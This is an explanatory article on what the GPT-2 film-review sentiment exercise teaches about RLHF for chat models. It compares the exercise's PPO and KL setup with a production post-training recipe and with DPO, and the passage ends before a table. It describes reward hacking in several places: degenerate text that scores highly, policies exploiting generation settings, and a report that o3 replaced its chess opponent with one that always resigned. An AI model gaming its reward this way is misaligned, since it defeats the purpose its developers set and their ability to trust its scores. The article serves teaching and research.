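# What sentiment-reward exercises teach, and mis-teach, about RLHF for chat models

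## The sentiment exercise and how chat models are trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same request, and train a separate network to predict them. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with that network. Together with other kinds of training, RLHF turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core of the method as "optimizing a proxy reward for human preferences with a distance-based regularizer". The proxy reward is the separate network's score, which stands in for the judgment a person would give. The regularizer penalizes the language model for moving too far from the version that training started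 with.

Many courses teach RLHF through a small exercise in which students train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplies the reward. The run takes about two hours on one graphics card and needs no human labelers. The exercise shares its central equation, and often its algorithm, with much larger projects, so students have some reason to expect chat models to behave the same way in training. How far they are right depends on which parts of the full procedure the exercise keeps.

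### The parts of RLHF

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The reward is a number that scores the finished response. Lambert notes in a lecture that in classical reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a known reward at each step, such as one point for every moment a pole stays balanced on a cart. In RLHF, a model of human preferences supplies a reward for the response as a whole, so the algorithm must determine which tokens deserve credit.

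*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In the second, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores answers. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about an 88 percent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Since only gaps count, the scores have no natural zero. In the third phase, reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the expected score of its answers.

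Pursued without restraint, a high score can lead the policy into text that no person would want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained on a penalized reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the response, r the original reward, π the policy and ρ the reference model. The logarithm compares how probable the response is under the two models. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.2 the response loses 0.6 from its reward. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, in units called nats. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and β is its coefficient.

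Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The same coefficient could lead to quite different divergences in repeated runs, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training, by at most 2 percent per update, to steer the divergence toward a chosen target.

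Most versions of the exercise use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to raise the penalized reward. The policy writes a batch of responses, and each receives its score. A second network, the critic, predicts at every token how much reward to expect. In language models, the critic is often a small attachment to the policy's own network, called the value head. The advantage is the result minus the prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Because PPO reuses each batch for several updates, it limits how much any one batch can change the policy. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a course unit, gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.25. With the usual limit of 0.2, the objective stops improving once the ratio for a token with a positive advantage passes 1.2. This limit, called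 clipping, is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model throughout the run.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the critic's prediction. If five responses score 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the average is 5 and their advantages are −3, −1, −1, 0 and +5. The usual version then divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation. GRPO requires extra sampling. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used large batches in *Rufus-Air* because the estimate becomes less noisy with more responses per prompt and more prompts per step.

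### The film-review exercise, step by step

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* presents the exercise as an example for TRL, the company's open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. It starts with the small version of GPT-2, after one pass of ordinary training on IMDb film reviews. The program loads this model twice, once as the policy and once as the frozen reference model.

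Each prompt is the first few tokens of a real review. The code discards very short reviews, which leaves 24,895. The settings give a range of 2 to 8 tokens for prompts and 4 to 16 for continuations, but the sampling function excludes the upper figure, so prompts have 2 to 7 tokens and continuations have 4 to 15. Many continuations therefore break off mid-sentence.

To compute the reward, the program joins the prompt and the continuation and passes the text to a classifier, a compact relative of Google's BERT network that has also trained on IMDb reviews. The classifier outputs two logits, one for "negative" and one for "positive". Logits are raw scores that are normally converted into probabilities, but the TRL example skips that step and uses the positive logit as the reward. The sentence "this movie was really bad!!" gets about −2.73, and the same sentence with "good" in place of "bad"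 gets about 2.56. As probabilities of a positive review, these would be roughly 0.6 percent and 99.2 percent. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if it were the reward, a text already at 99 percent could earn almost no more, whereas a logit can keep rising as the text grows more emphatic.

The policy writes 256 continuations, the classifier scores them, and PPO makes four passes over the batch before the cycle repeats with new prompts. The KL penalty's coefficient starts at 0.2 and adjusts to move the KL divergence toward a target of 6 nats. The Hugging Face page for the finished model, *gpt2-imdb-pos*, lists 100 such steps, or 25,600 samples. The settings in the TRL example stop at 20,000 samples, which makes 79 batches. With continuations of the lengths used in the example, the policy writes fewer than 250,000 tokens, about as many as two long novels, in the longer of the two runs.

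Training visibly changed the text. One prompt on the finished model's page begins with a reviewer's love for "John's work". The original model continued it with a muddled complaint that scored −1.90, while the trained model recommended the film and scored 4.16. In the TRL example, the mean reward on a sample of sixteen prompts rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. Sixteen prompts are a small sample, and the scores come from the same classifier that supplied the reward in training. The scores show that the optimization worked, but the example does not test whether a reader would find the new continuations better.

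Students carry out only the last of the three phases that Rafailov and colleagues describe. The supervised training is already done, and the classifier takes the place of a reward model. Nobody compares pairs of GPT-2's continuations. The only human judgments in the exercise are the positive and negative labels on the IMDb reviews, which people wrote and labeled for another purpose.

### Where the exercise comes from and who teaches it

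Hugging Face took most of its settings from Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, whose 2019 experiments included what they called a mock sentiment task. They wanted to study their method in a controlled setting, particularly how many human judgments it needs, and a simulated human was more convenient for this than a real one. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and defined the true reward as the classifier's log odds that a text is positive. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 received excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and continued each by 24 tokens. The simulated human always chose the continuation with the highest reward from several options.

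With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the team could train a reward model that worked nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. Because the reward was known, they could also estimate the best result any policy could reach at a given divergence and measure how far PPO fell short of it. The task thus served as a test of the algorithm, and Ziegler and colleagues called its reward "somewhat artificial". Hugging Face's adaptation still tests the algorithm, but it trains the TRL policy directly on the classifier and so leaves out the question about human judgments. The main runs in 2019 were also far longer, using two million continuations, 78 times as many as the finished TRL model saw.

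The exercise has since spread through courses and software. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains people for technical work on AI safety. In the arena-in-12-weeks version of its RLHF material, students build a PPO trainer for GPT-2 and try it first on an even simpler reward, the number of full stops in the text, and then on a sentiment reward. *rlhf gpt2* (2025), a write-up inspired by ARENA's course, trains GPT-2 on a single fixed opening about a movie and uses the classifier's probability as the reward, not its logit.

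A university assignment, *Homework 2*, also uses Hugging Face's two models, but students write the update rule themselves, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Prompts run to 64 tokens and continuations to 48, each batch holds four reviews, and the reward is again a probability. The training code has no reference model or KL penalty. In a separate part of the assignment, students inspect real human feedback in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose between pairs of assistant responses.

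Software libraries have helped keep the task in use. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for the trlX library, introduces the library with a few lines of code that train GPT-2 using a classifier's positive score as the reward. Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples*, a later page of the TRL documentation, still lists the original notebook alongside a PPO script for the same dataset.

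Researchers also use the task. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning and needed to compare it with PPO. In one of their three tests, they gave a larger GPT-2 the beginnings of IMDb reviews and used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation from each pair. They then plotted reward against KL divergence across 22 training runs, which was possible only because the classifier defined the true reward. The other two tests, on summaries and dialogue, had no true reward, so they used GPT-4 to judge which of two texts was better.

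These versions differ in ways that affect what a student sees. The reward may or may not have a ceiling, and the KL penalty may be adaptive, fixed or absent. The prompts may be drawn from a set of thousands, or the same prompt may be used every time. A student who trained with REINFORCE and no penalty has met different problems from one who ran the TRL notebook.

### Training a chat model: the Rufus-Air recipe

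The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them after the first, text-prediction stage. Chang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, complain that accounts of this later training often resemble a system card and omit the details another team would need. Their own report, from September 2026, is one of the fuller exceptions. It describes how they trained Rufus-Air from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Rufus-Air is an open recipe on a mid-sized model, so it is only a proxy for what the leading labs do. Their pipelines may have different stages, a different order and much larger budgets.

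The recipe has eight stages, each starting from the model that the previous one produced:

1. supervised fine-tuning
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning
3. reinforcement learning on coding
4. reinforcement learning on instruction following
5. general tool use
6. coding as an agent
7. searching the web as an agent
8. RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning used more compute than any other stage that the team could account for. It took some 13 days on 512 graphics processors, with about nine million examples from 17 public datasets. The team believes that much of the model's ability comes from this stage and that the later stages refine it. In the sentiment exercise, the corresponding step is GPT-2's single training pass over film reviews, which is completed before the student begins.

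The next two stages use verifiable rewards, which come from a check rather than a learned judge. For 121,161 problems in mathematics, science and logic, a program compares the model's answer with a known one or runs a checker on it. For 29,405 programming problems, the reward is 1 if the model's code passes all the selected tests and 0 otherwise. Lambert points out that the policy-gradient algorithms are the same as in RLHF and only the source of the reward changes. In the reasoning stage, the team dropped problems that the model solved more than 80 percent of the time or never solved, because neither kind gives a useful signal.

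Training for instruction following uses both kinds of reward. The team made about 27,000 prompts and conversations with explicit requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Python functions check the requirements that a program can verify, and another language model judges the rest against a list of criteria. The three agent stages then train the model in environments where it calls tools, edits code or searches the web. A single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

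RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how exposed each reward is to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Putting RLHF last shortens the time the policy spends training against the weakest reward. Instruction following still comes fourth even though its judge is a language model, because the team thought this judge would be hard to exploit, so the order does not run strictly from hard checks to soft judgments. The order also does not protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. The team reports that this order worked but does not claim that it is the best.

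The stage aimed to address final answers that had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and harmful or incoherent answers, which no earlier reward had explicitly covered. The team used an existing open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for the reward and commissioned no new human labels. Human feedback is therefore indirect here too, though it comes through a model built to compare answers to open-ended requests. The model's scores, like the raw logits in the TRL exercise, have no upper bound, and Chang and colleagues warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

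Choosing the prompts was also difficult. Training on all of HH-RLHF, the dataset that students inspect in *Homework 2*, damaged the model's coding and instruction following. The more varied HelpSteer3 dataset was hard for the reward model to score reliably, and training on it raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. The team settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after removing examples with empty or otherwise degenerate responses. It used only the prompts, without the human choices that came with them.

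The training used GRPO, with 768 prompts per batch and five responses to each. A linear length penalty lowered the positive scores of over-long responses and left negative scores unchanged. The team released the model from iteration 29. If each iteration used one batch, the policy had by then written about 111,000 responses, about four times the number in the TRL exercise. That difference is minor, but each response could run to 30,000 tokens and answered a person's request to an assistant rather than continuing the first few words of a film review.

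Afterwards the team tested the model on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, another company's language model, compared each answer with one from an early GPT-4. The win rate rose from 83.06 to 89.05 percent on the hard prompts and from 38.56 to 52.97 percent on creative writing. Since the judge was not the model that supplied the reward, these gains are better evidence of quality than a rising reward curve would be. They still rest on one training run and one automated judge, and in creative writing Rufus-Air remained behind GLM-4.5-Air, the chat model released by the base model's developers, which scored 60.3 percent. To check whether the training had harmed the model's other abilities, the team also monitored mathematics and instruction-following tests during the stage, and scores on these changed by at most 1.3 points.

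The table sets the TRL version of the exercise beside the Amazon recipe.

| | Sentiment exercise (Hugging Face) | Production post-training (Chang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt variety | Openings of IMDb film reviews, two to seven tokens long | Mathematics, science, puzzles, code, multi-turn conversations, tool use, web search; 75,815 assistant prompts in the RLHF stage |
| Response length | 4 to 15 tokens | Limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the stage; 30,000 in the RLHF stage |
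| Source of reward | Raw positive logit of a film-review classifier | Answer checkers, code tests, rules, language-model judges and, in the RLHF stage, a learned preference model |
| Number of rewards | One, minus the KL penalty | A separate reward design for each of seven reinforcement-learning stages; a length penalty in the RLHF stage |
| What is measured afterwards | Score from the same classifier, with sample texts | Win rates from a separate judge, plus tests of reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use |

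## What students conclude from the exercise

Some courses present the sentiment exercise as preparation for larger systems. Cognitive Class, an online course site, has learners build a "Happy" and a "Pessimistic" language model from IMDb data, asks them to imagine using the pair to train customer service agents, and promises practical experience for "real-world applications". Student write-ups and teaching pages contain six expectations that a learner could carry from GPT-2 to a chat model. Writers state some of them outright. The others are inferred from the settings people copy or the way the exercise is built. There seems to be no survey of how many students hold any of the six.

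The most detailed student record is the August 2025 write-up of the ARENA-inspired project that trained GPT-2 to continue one fixed opening, in most runs "This movie was really". Its author made more than 50 runs. GPT-2 already tends to continue that opening with praise, so most of the runs rewarded negative reviews, which were harder to learn. A typical run had 200 phases. In each phase, the policy wrote a fresh batch of continuations and then went through about 16 updates. The author calls the resulting model "still quite stupid" and notes that its text does not read like a real IMDb review.

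### The KL coefficient is the main control, and a good value carries over

In the project's first comparison of settings for negative reviews, five of six runs used a KL coefficient of 2.5, and their mean reward rose by only about 0.10 in 200 phases. The sixth used 1.0 and a larger bonus for varied output, and gained about 0.65. The author concluded that the earlier runs had been held back too much and lowered the coefficient further. A run at 0.75 reached the reward set for stopping training after 147 phases, and a run at 0.5 reached it after 90. After reading the samples, the author decided that both values were too loose and that 1.0 had been better. Later runs used 0.8. An adaptive coefficient controlled the divergence better but was "not a full fix". Across these runs, changing the KL coefficient seemed to take the model from learning almost nothing to learning too well, although other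 settings changed too.

Teaching pages make the same point more strongly. *PPO RLHF Loop*, a project guide, calls the KL term the "single most important knob in the entire alignment stack" and has students lower the coefficient to watch reward hacking begin. *Challenges and Frontiers*, a chapter of a draft online textbook, states that "every RLHF system uses a KL penalty" and explains that the penalty does not remove the flaws in a reward but only slows the policy's exploitation of them.

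The mathematics gives students a good reason to focus on the coefficient β. For a fixed reward r and reference model ρ, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Clawdemy's *Practice*, a worked exercise, applies this to three responses with reference probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1. With β at 0.5, the first response rises to 81 percent. The same calculation gives 62 percent with β at 2 and 99.6 percent with β at 0.1. Since the classifier and the starting model are fixed in the sentiment exercise, students can adjust only β.

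The belief that a good value carries over is mostly unstated. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL divergence "between 0 and 10" but does not mention response length. In 2026 sarimahsan101, a computer engineering student, published a model in *PPO-GPT2-IMDB* that was trained with a starting coefficient of 0.2 and a target of 6 nats. The original TRL notebook used the same figures, but its reward was a raw logit, while the student's was a probability. The student does not claim that the figures suit every reward, but anyone who copies them may assume they do.

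Some teachers warn against this assumption. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet* lists setting β "by feel" as a common mistake and advises choosing it by the divergence that training produces. The reason is that doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert tells students that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has different best practices for this kind of restraint. The evidence from chat models is in the section on how soon the KL penalty limits training.

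### Over-optimized text is visibly broken

Two of the project's early runs, which rewarded positive reviews, began producing nonsense near phase 60 of 200. One produced strings such as "BAD, BAD, Kyle". The other repeated "to good one good" and still scored above 0.9 out of 1. Anyone reading a line of this output would know something had gone wrong.

Later failures were milder. The runs at 0.5 and 0.75 produced grammatical complaints that repeatedly used "awful", "terrible" and "bad", some of which scored above 0.99. After reading a few samples beside their scores, the author called this a clear sign of reward hacking and contrasted it with a sample that scored 0.84, which had more specific criticism and flowed more naturally.

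Courses teach students to expect this kind of failure. Hugging Face's FAQ gives excessive exclamation marks and emojis as an example. In the textbook chapter's demonstration, a model asked for the capital of France answers correctly and then adds a row of exclamation marks and superlatives. A tutorial by the research group EleutherAI on training GPT-2 to write negative reviews warns that without a KL penalty, models often produce "gibberish that satisfies the RM" (reward model). Students who follow arena-in-12-weeks reward full stops and learn that an unrestrained policy will fill its text with abbreviations, version numbers and choppy sentences.

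The samples in this exercise are also easy to read, because each continuation is at most a short paragraph on a familiar subject and the reward measures one obvious quality. The code in *Homework 2* prints the texts every ten steps. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a log of the original TRL experiment, includes a table of prompts, continuations and rewards at each step. It recommends reading the table as a pleasant way to pass the time during training. According to Hugging Face, some problems are hard to see in the metrics but "very obvious if you look at the generations". Its examples are bugs and text cut off too soon, but a student could easily apply the advice to reward hacking too.

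Not every student comes to believe this. sarimahsan101 gave the trained model the opening "I would not recommend this movie because" and reports that it may continue with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!" The continuation is fluent and earns a high reward, and the only sign of a problem is that it contradicts the prompt. The student calls this reward hacking.

In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, slopez, a learner on another course, describes a similar lab that uses a toxicity classifier. Mean toxicity fell by 10 percent, but slopez could not see what the training had improved. The pair of texts with the largest difference in score were two ordinary sentences about a girl named Alice and her sick mother. slopez suspected that the model had only learned to get good scores from the classifier, despite the KL penalty, and asked for a lab with a visible benefit. The section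 on what reward hacking looks like covers whether people can spot it in chat models.

### The instabilities that matter are PPO's own

Students who write PPO themselves learn to watch several curves. Value loss measures how badly the critic predicts reward. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a sharp fall means it has settled on a few. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability has changed by more than the clipping limit since the policy generated the batch. In arena-in-12-weeks, students hand in their PPO learning curves with diagnostics like these.

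The two runs that collapsed in the 2025 project, with exploding value loss and falling entropy, fit this picture well. The author traced the collapse to using generalized advantage estimation, which passes the critic's later errors back to earlier tokens, while also crediting the final reward to every token. If a 30-token text scores 0.9 and every token receives that score, the rewards add up to 27, so the critic has to predict totals far larger than any score the classifier gives. The author switched to a simpler estimate, in which each token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction and only the last token's advantage uses the real reward. After that, the collapse did not return in the same form.

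Most of the later work also went into the algorithm. The author raised the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.3, which sped up learning, and halved the largest gradient allowed in an update, after which the text seemed more natural. Initializing the value head differently made its predictions settle sooner, but a change to reward scaling made them drift and brought back repetitive text. The project's closing table lists twelve changes. One is to the wording of the prompt, and the rest are to settings of the algorithm, the penalty or the sampling.

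Because the exercise uses a frozen classifier, fixed-length continuations, and uniform or even identical prompts, little outside the PPO code can go wrong. A student who sees a bad curve therefore has good reason to look there first.

Even so, Weights & Biases record that the policy in the original TRL experiment exploited features of the library's text generation, a problem that came from outside PPO's update rule. Hugging Face explain that the estimated KL divergence, a sum of log ratios over the sampled tokens, should be positive on average if the program samples from the policy's full distribution. Some generation settings break that condition, such as a minimum length, which makes the program ignore the token that ends a text until the text is long enough. The policy can then give the ending token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones, and the estimate can turn negative.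 A negative estimate turns the KL penalty into a bonus, which may be easier to exploit than the sentiment score. Turning such settings off fixes this. The section on instabilities covers further problems in chat-model runs.

### Reward climbs quickly, and preference data can be collected once

The exercise is attractive partly because it is fast. The best-known version takes 100 steps, and in the log from Weights & Biases, the first ten or so produce a broad range of mediocre reviews before rewards become consistently high. For the model that sarimahsan101 trained, the mean reward rose from 0.37 to 0.98, and the worst score on the test prompts rose from 0.004 to 0.90. In the 2025 project, reward began to climb steeply after about 500 updates with the coefficient at 0.5, and after about 700 with it at 0.75.

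This is partly because the model has to learn little that is new. In most versions of the exercise, GPT-2 has already been trained on film reviews and writes some favorable ones before reinforcement learning begins, so PPO only has to make them more common. The reward also responds to single words, so the policy can receive a useful signal without a long run of correct choices.

Course advice can strengthen the impression that RLHF is a short final step. Tsvilodub's *Sheet 4.1 Supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning* tells students that common practice favors large batches and short training, perhaps a single pass over the data, to avoid undesired effects. The sheet cites the report on Meta's Llama 2 models for some of these details and adds that there are "no proven results". It then refers students to the TRL sentiment example and suggests the approach may be useful in their own work.

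The exercise itself suggests that developers need to collect preference data only once, though none of these writers claims this. The student downloads a finished classifier, and nobody checks whether it still judges the policy's writing correctly as that writing changes. *Homework 2* asks students to assume that the classifier provides "ground truth" labels, which leaves no reason to collect more. Tsvilodub explains that a reward model saves developers from having to ask people about thousands of samples during training, so a student could conclude that people give all their judgments before reinforcement learning starts.

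Researchers who use the task may be well aware that it simplifies RLHF. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) state that they use a fixed sentiment classifier instead of a reward model trained on human feedback during the run. The Rufus-Air team also used a fixed reward, so the practice is not limited to the classroom.

### Only the rewarded property changes

Anand and Getzen compared a GPT-2 model before and after PPO trained it to write positive text. Its mean sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80, but almost all the weights that changed still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, where 1 means the direction is identical.

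The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that promote negative words. Each layer of GPT-2 contains stored vectors that make certain words more likely when the text activates them. They found vectors associated with words such as "useless", "mediocre" and "horrendous", and PPO had left these almost unchanged. The trained model mostly avoided negative text by giving negative ideas less weight as it processed a prompt. When the researchers multiplied the activations of the most negative vectors by ten, the mean sentiment score fell back to 0.43. They concluded that PPO lets the model "preserve its pretrained behavior" while steering it away from negative output.

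EleutherAI's tutorial also makes training appear to change only a small part of the model. By default, the training library changes only the last two layers. After the opening "This movie was really", "good" and "bad" were about equally likely as the next word in the original model, while "bad" was about 7.5 times as likely as "good" in the trained model. Copying the activity of two small components from the trained model into the original was enough to make "bad" more likely there too. The tutorial covers one prompt and presents its findings as a starting point, but a student may still conclude that training adds a small switch to an otherwise unchanged model.

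The way most versions measure success encourages this view. The program records sentiment and KL divergence, and the small GPT-2 model has few other skills that a student would think to test. *Homework 2* is an exception because students are told to save the trained model for a further exercise with three benchmark tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and choosing the more plausible continuation of a sentence. The contradictory review that sarimahsan101 published is also evidence that the model became less faithful to its prompt as it became more positive. A chat model has more skills to lose, as the Rufus-Air team's trials with HH-RLHF showed.

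### Model size has a simple effect on reward hacking

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, and a student can switch between them by changing a name in the code. The 2025 project trained all four, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models wrote better English but earned lower rewards. They also moved further from their reference models, and their next-token predictions became more certain. Its author concluded that larger models "exploit the reward more often" and that smaller ones are more stable because they have fewer parameters.

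All four runs used the same settings. The author says this was only meant to show the differences between sizes, and that the larger models would need lower learning rates, a smaller KL coefficient, a longer warm-up and fewer phases. The author also admits that the link between size and certainty is not yet clear. These cautions are easy to miss beside a chart with one reward curve for each size.

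*Challenges and Frontiers* teaches a similar rule, that reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter", but on different grounds. The chapter argues that a weak model may find a flaw in the reward by accident, while a strong one will search for flaws systematically. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3, which was asked to win a chess game and replaced the opposing program with one that always resigned. The comparison is between models of very different ability and does not depend on GPT-2.

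Other teaching pages treat model size as a practical matter. Hugging Face advises students to debug with a small model and scale up once the program works, but warns that a small model may lack the capacity for a complicated task. Tsvilodub tells students that developers usually choose models with at least a billion parameters for RLHF, because most are meant to become general assistants and a poor starting model is hard to repair. Neither Hugging Face nor Tsvilodub predicts how reward hacking will change with model size, which is discussed in the section on what reward hacking looks like.

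## Three views of what the exercise is worth

The six expectations carry over to chat models only where the exercise resembles how those models are trained, and people who work with sentiment tasks disagree about how close the resemblance is. Few have argued the question directly, so most of the arguments come from the reasons researchers gave for choosing the task, or from results they published for another purpose. One view is that the exercise is a small version of RLHF. Another is that its reward is so easy to earn that the exercise misleads. A third is that the small model is acceptable and only the sentiment reward is a problem.

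### RLHF in miniature

One argument for the exercise is that it teaches the same steps, in the same order, that a team follows when it trains an assistant with PPO. In the TRL version, the student samples text from a policy, scores it, subtracts a KL penalty and applies a PPO update. Most of the code can stay if the student swaps the classifier for a reward model and the film reviews for questions to an assistant.

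Shengyi Huang and two colleagues studied that program closely in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They took the code OpenAI released with its 2019 experiments, which they considered "very well-evaluated and benchmarked", and rebuilt it in a current framework. The original ran only on one kind of rented machine with eight graphics cards. Some of its data no longer existed in usable form, so the team ran the original code on substitute data and compared it with their own version. The learning curves were nearly identical on both of OpenAI's style tasks, positive sentiment and vivid description. The team listed about twenty implementation details that matter for such a match. They also found that two frameworks implement the same optimizer differently, which the section on instabilities covers.

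The result is good evidence that a learner can check a small RLHF program against a known answer, which an outsider can rarely do with a production run. The reproduced tasks were somewhat richer than the classroom version because their reward models were trained on people's choices between continuations rather than on review labels.

The classroom version has an advantage because its true reward is known. When Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the best possible policy, PPO was still well short of it after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. If the reward had been unknown, they could not have told whether slow optimization or a poor reward model was responsible.

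Rafailov and colleagues chose film reviews for the same reason. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the best policy, and rearranging, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Every response to a prompt shares the same Z(x), so it drops out of the difference between two rewards, and under the Bradley–Terry model only the difference matters. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a prediction of which response a person would choose. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the implied chance that a person prefers the first is 80 percent. DPO adjusts the policy so that these predictions fit the recorded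 choices.

A fair comparison between DPO and PPO has to measure both reward and KL divergence, because a method can get a slightly higher reward by moving much further from the reference model. To plot this trade-off on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO divergence targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, ran DPO with β between 0.05 and 5, and tested each policy after every 100 steps. DPO had the better trade-off throughout, even though it was trained only on which of two continuations the classifier scored higher, while one version of PPO was trained directly on the scores.

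The ranking held up less well on other tasks than the plot suggests. In Rafailov and colleagues' other tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference about 61 percent of the time and PPO's about 57 percent. On dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a 2.8-billion-parameter base model with no preference training, so they compared DPO with sampling 128 answers and keeping the best. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) then reported the opposite order on dialogue and programming. PPO's answers beat DPO's in dialogue, with GPT-4 again the judge, and in one programming test a 34-billion-parameter model that had scored 10.3 and 15.2 percent on two measures fell to zero on both after DPO. Differences in tuning may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the film-review experiment showed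 clearly how efficiently the two methods optimize a known reward but was a poor guide to which one makes the better assistant or programmer.

Researchers still find the task useful because they can set the reward themselves. *PITA* (2025) presents a method that steers a model while it writes, and reports sentiment and KL divergence on 5,000 film-review prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a study of raters who disagree, simulates a minority group whose score is 70 percent sentiment and 30 percent conciseness, weights that nobody would know for real raters.

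### The objection that the reward is too easy

One objection to the exercise is that GPT-2 can already write favorable reviews, so students watch a model do more of what it already does. On this view, they will learn the wrong things about tasks where good answers are rare or hard to recognize.

The exercise requires only a small change from the reference model. Suppose a share p of the reference model's continuations are good enough. A policy that writes only those, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference model. If half the continuations qualify, that is 0.7 nats. The TRL notebook's target of 6 nats is enough to select texts that GPT-2 writes about once in 400 attempts. A behavior that appears once in a million attempts would need 13.8 nats, and a run of 25,600 samples would probably contain no example of it for the reward to reinforce.

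Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, applied TRL's version of PPO to harder problems than the sentiment exercise. They used the exercise's film reviews to check that their changes to the library had not broken anything. GPT-2 and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model both improved steadily, whether the reward came from the usual classifier or from a simple rule-based sentiment score. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve, and they suspected a software incompatibility.

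Padula and Soemers then trained a small model to add five digits, with a reward that shrank as the error grew. Without a bonus for varied output, the model soon answered 23 to every problem. The average sum of five random digits is 22.5, so 23 is a sensible guess for a model that has not learned to add. With the bonus, the model did better but never became fully reliable. The last task was to fill in missing parts of board-game descriptions written in a formal language. A description that failed to compile received no reward, and a playable one received more if its games were balanced, finished in time and produced a winner. Ordinary supervised training brought Pythia to an average reward of about 0.3 out of 1 on the harder examples, and none of the 11 PPO runs improved on that. They concluded that direct reinforcement learning may suit "relatively minor changes, such as alignment" better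 than learning new tasks.

That conclusion is too broad for larger models today. The arithmetic run started from an untrained network, and the game task may have been too hard for Pythia. The RLHF Book, the online version of Lambert's textbook, describes how developers now use reinforcement learning to train base models on mathematics problems, after which the models write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The experiment is still a fair warning about the exercise, because the same library that worked on film reviews at the first attempt failed on another task with a model of similar size.

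#### Style and summarization in the 2019 experiments

Ziegler and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they applied the same method and the same 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to both easy and hard tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued book excerpts, and people judged which continuation was the most positive and happy or the most vividly descriptive. In the two summarization tasks, it read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post (the TL;DR dataset) or a news article (CNN/Daily Mail) and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. In all four tasks, workers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four outputs.

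The team also compared two ways of collecting these choices. In the simpler one, people judged only text from the original model, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the other, people judged the policy's latest text throughout the run, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The team tried the second method because they worried that a reward model trained on the original model's writing might misjudge a policy that now wrote differently.

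The table gives the share of test cases in which a majority of three labelers preferred the first-named model. Each comparison used 1,024 excerpts, posts or articles.

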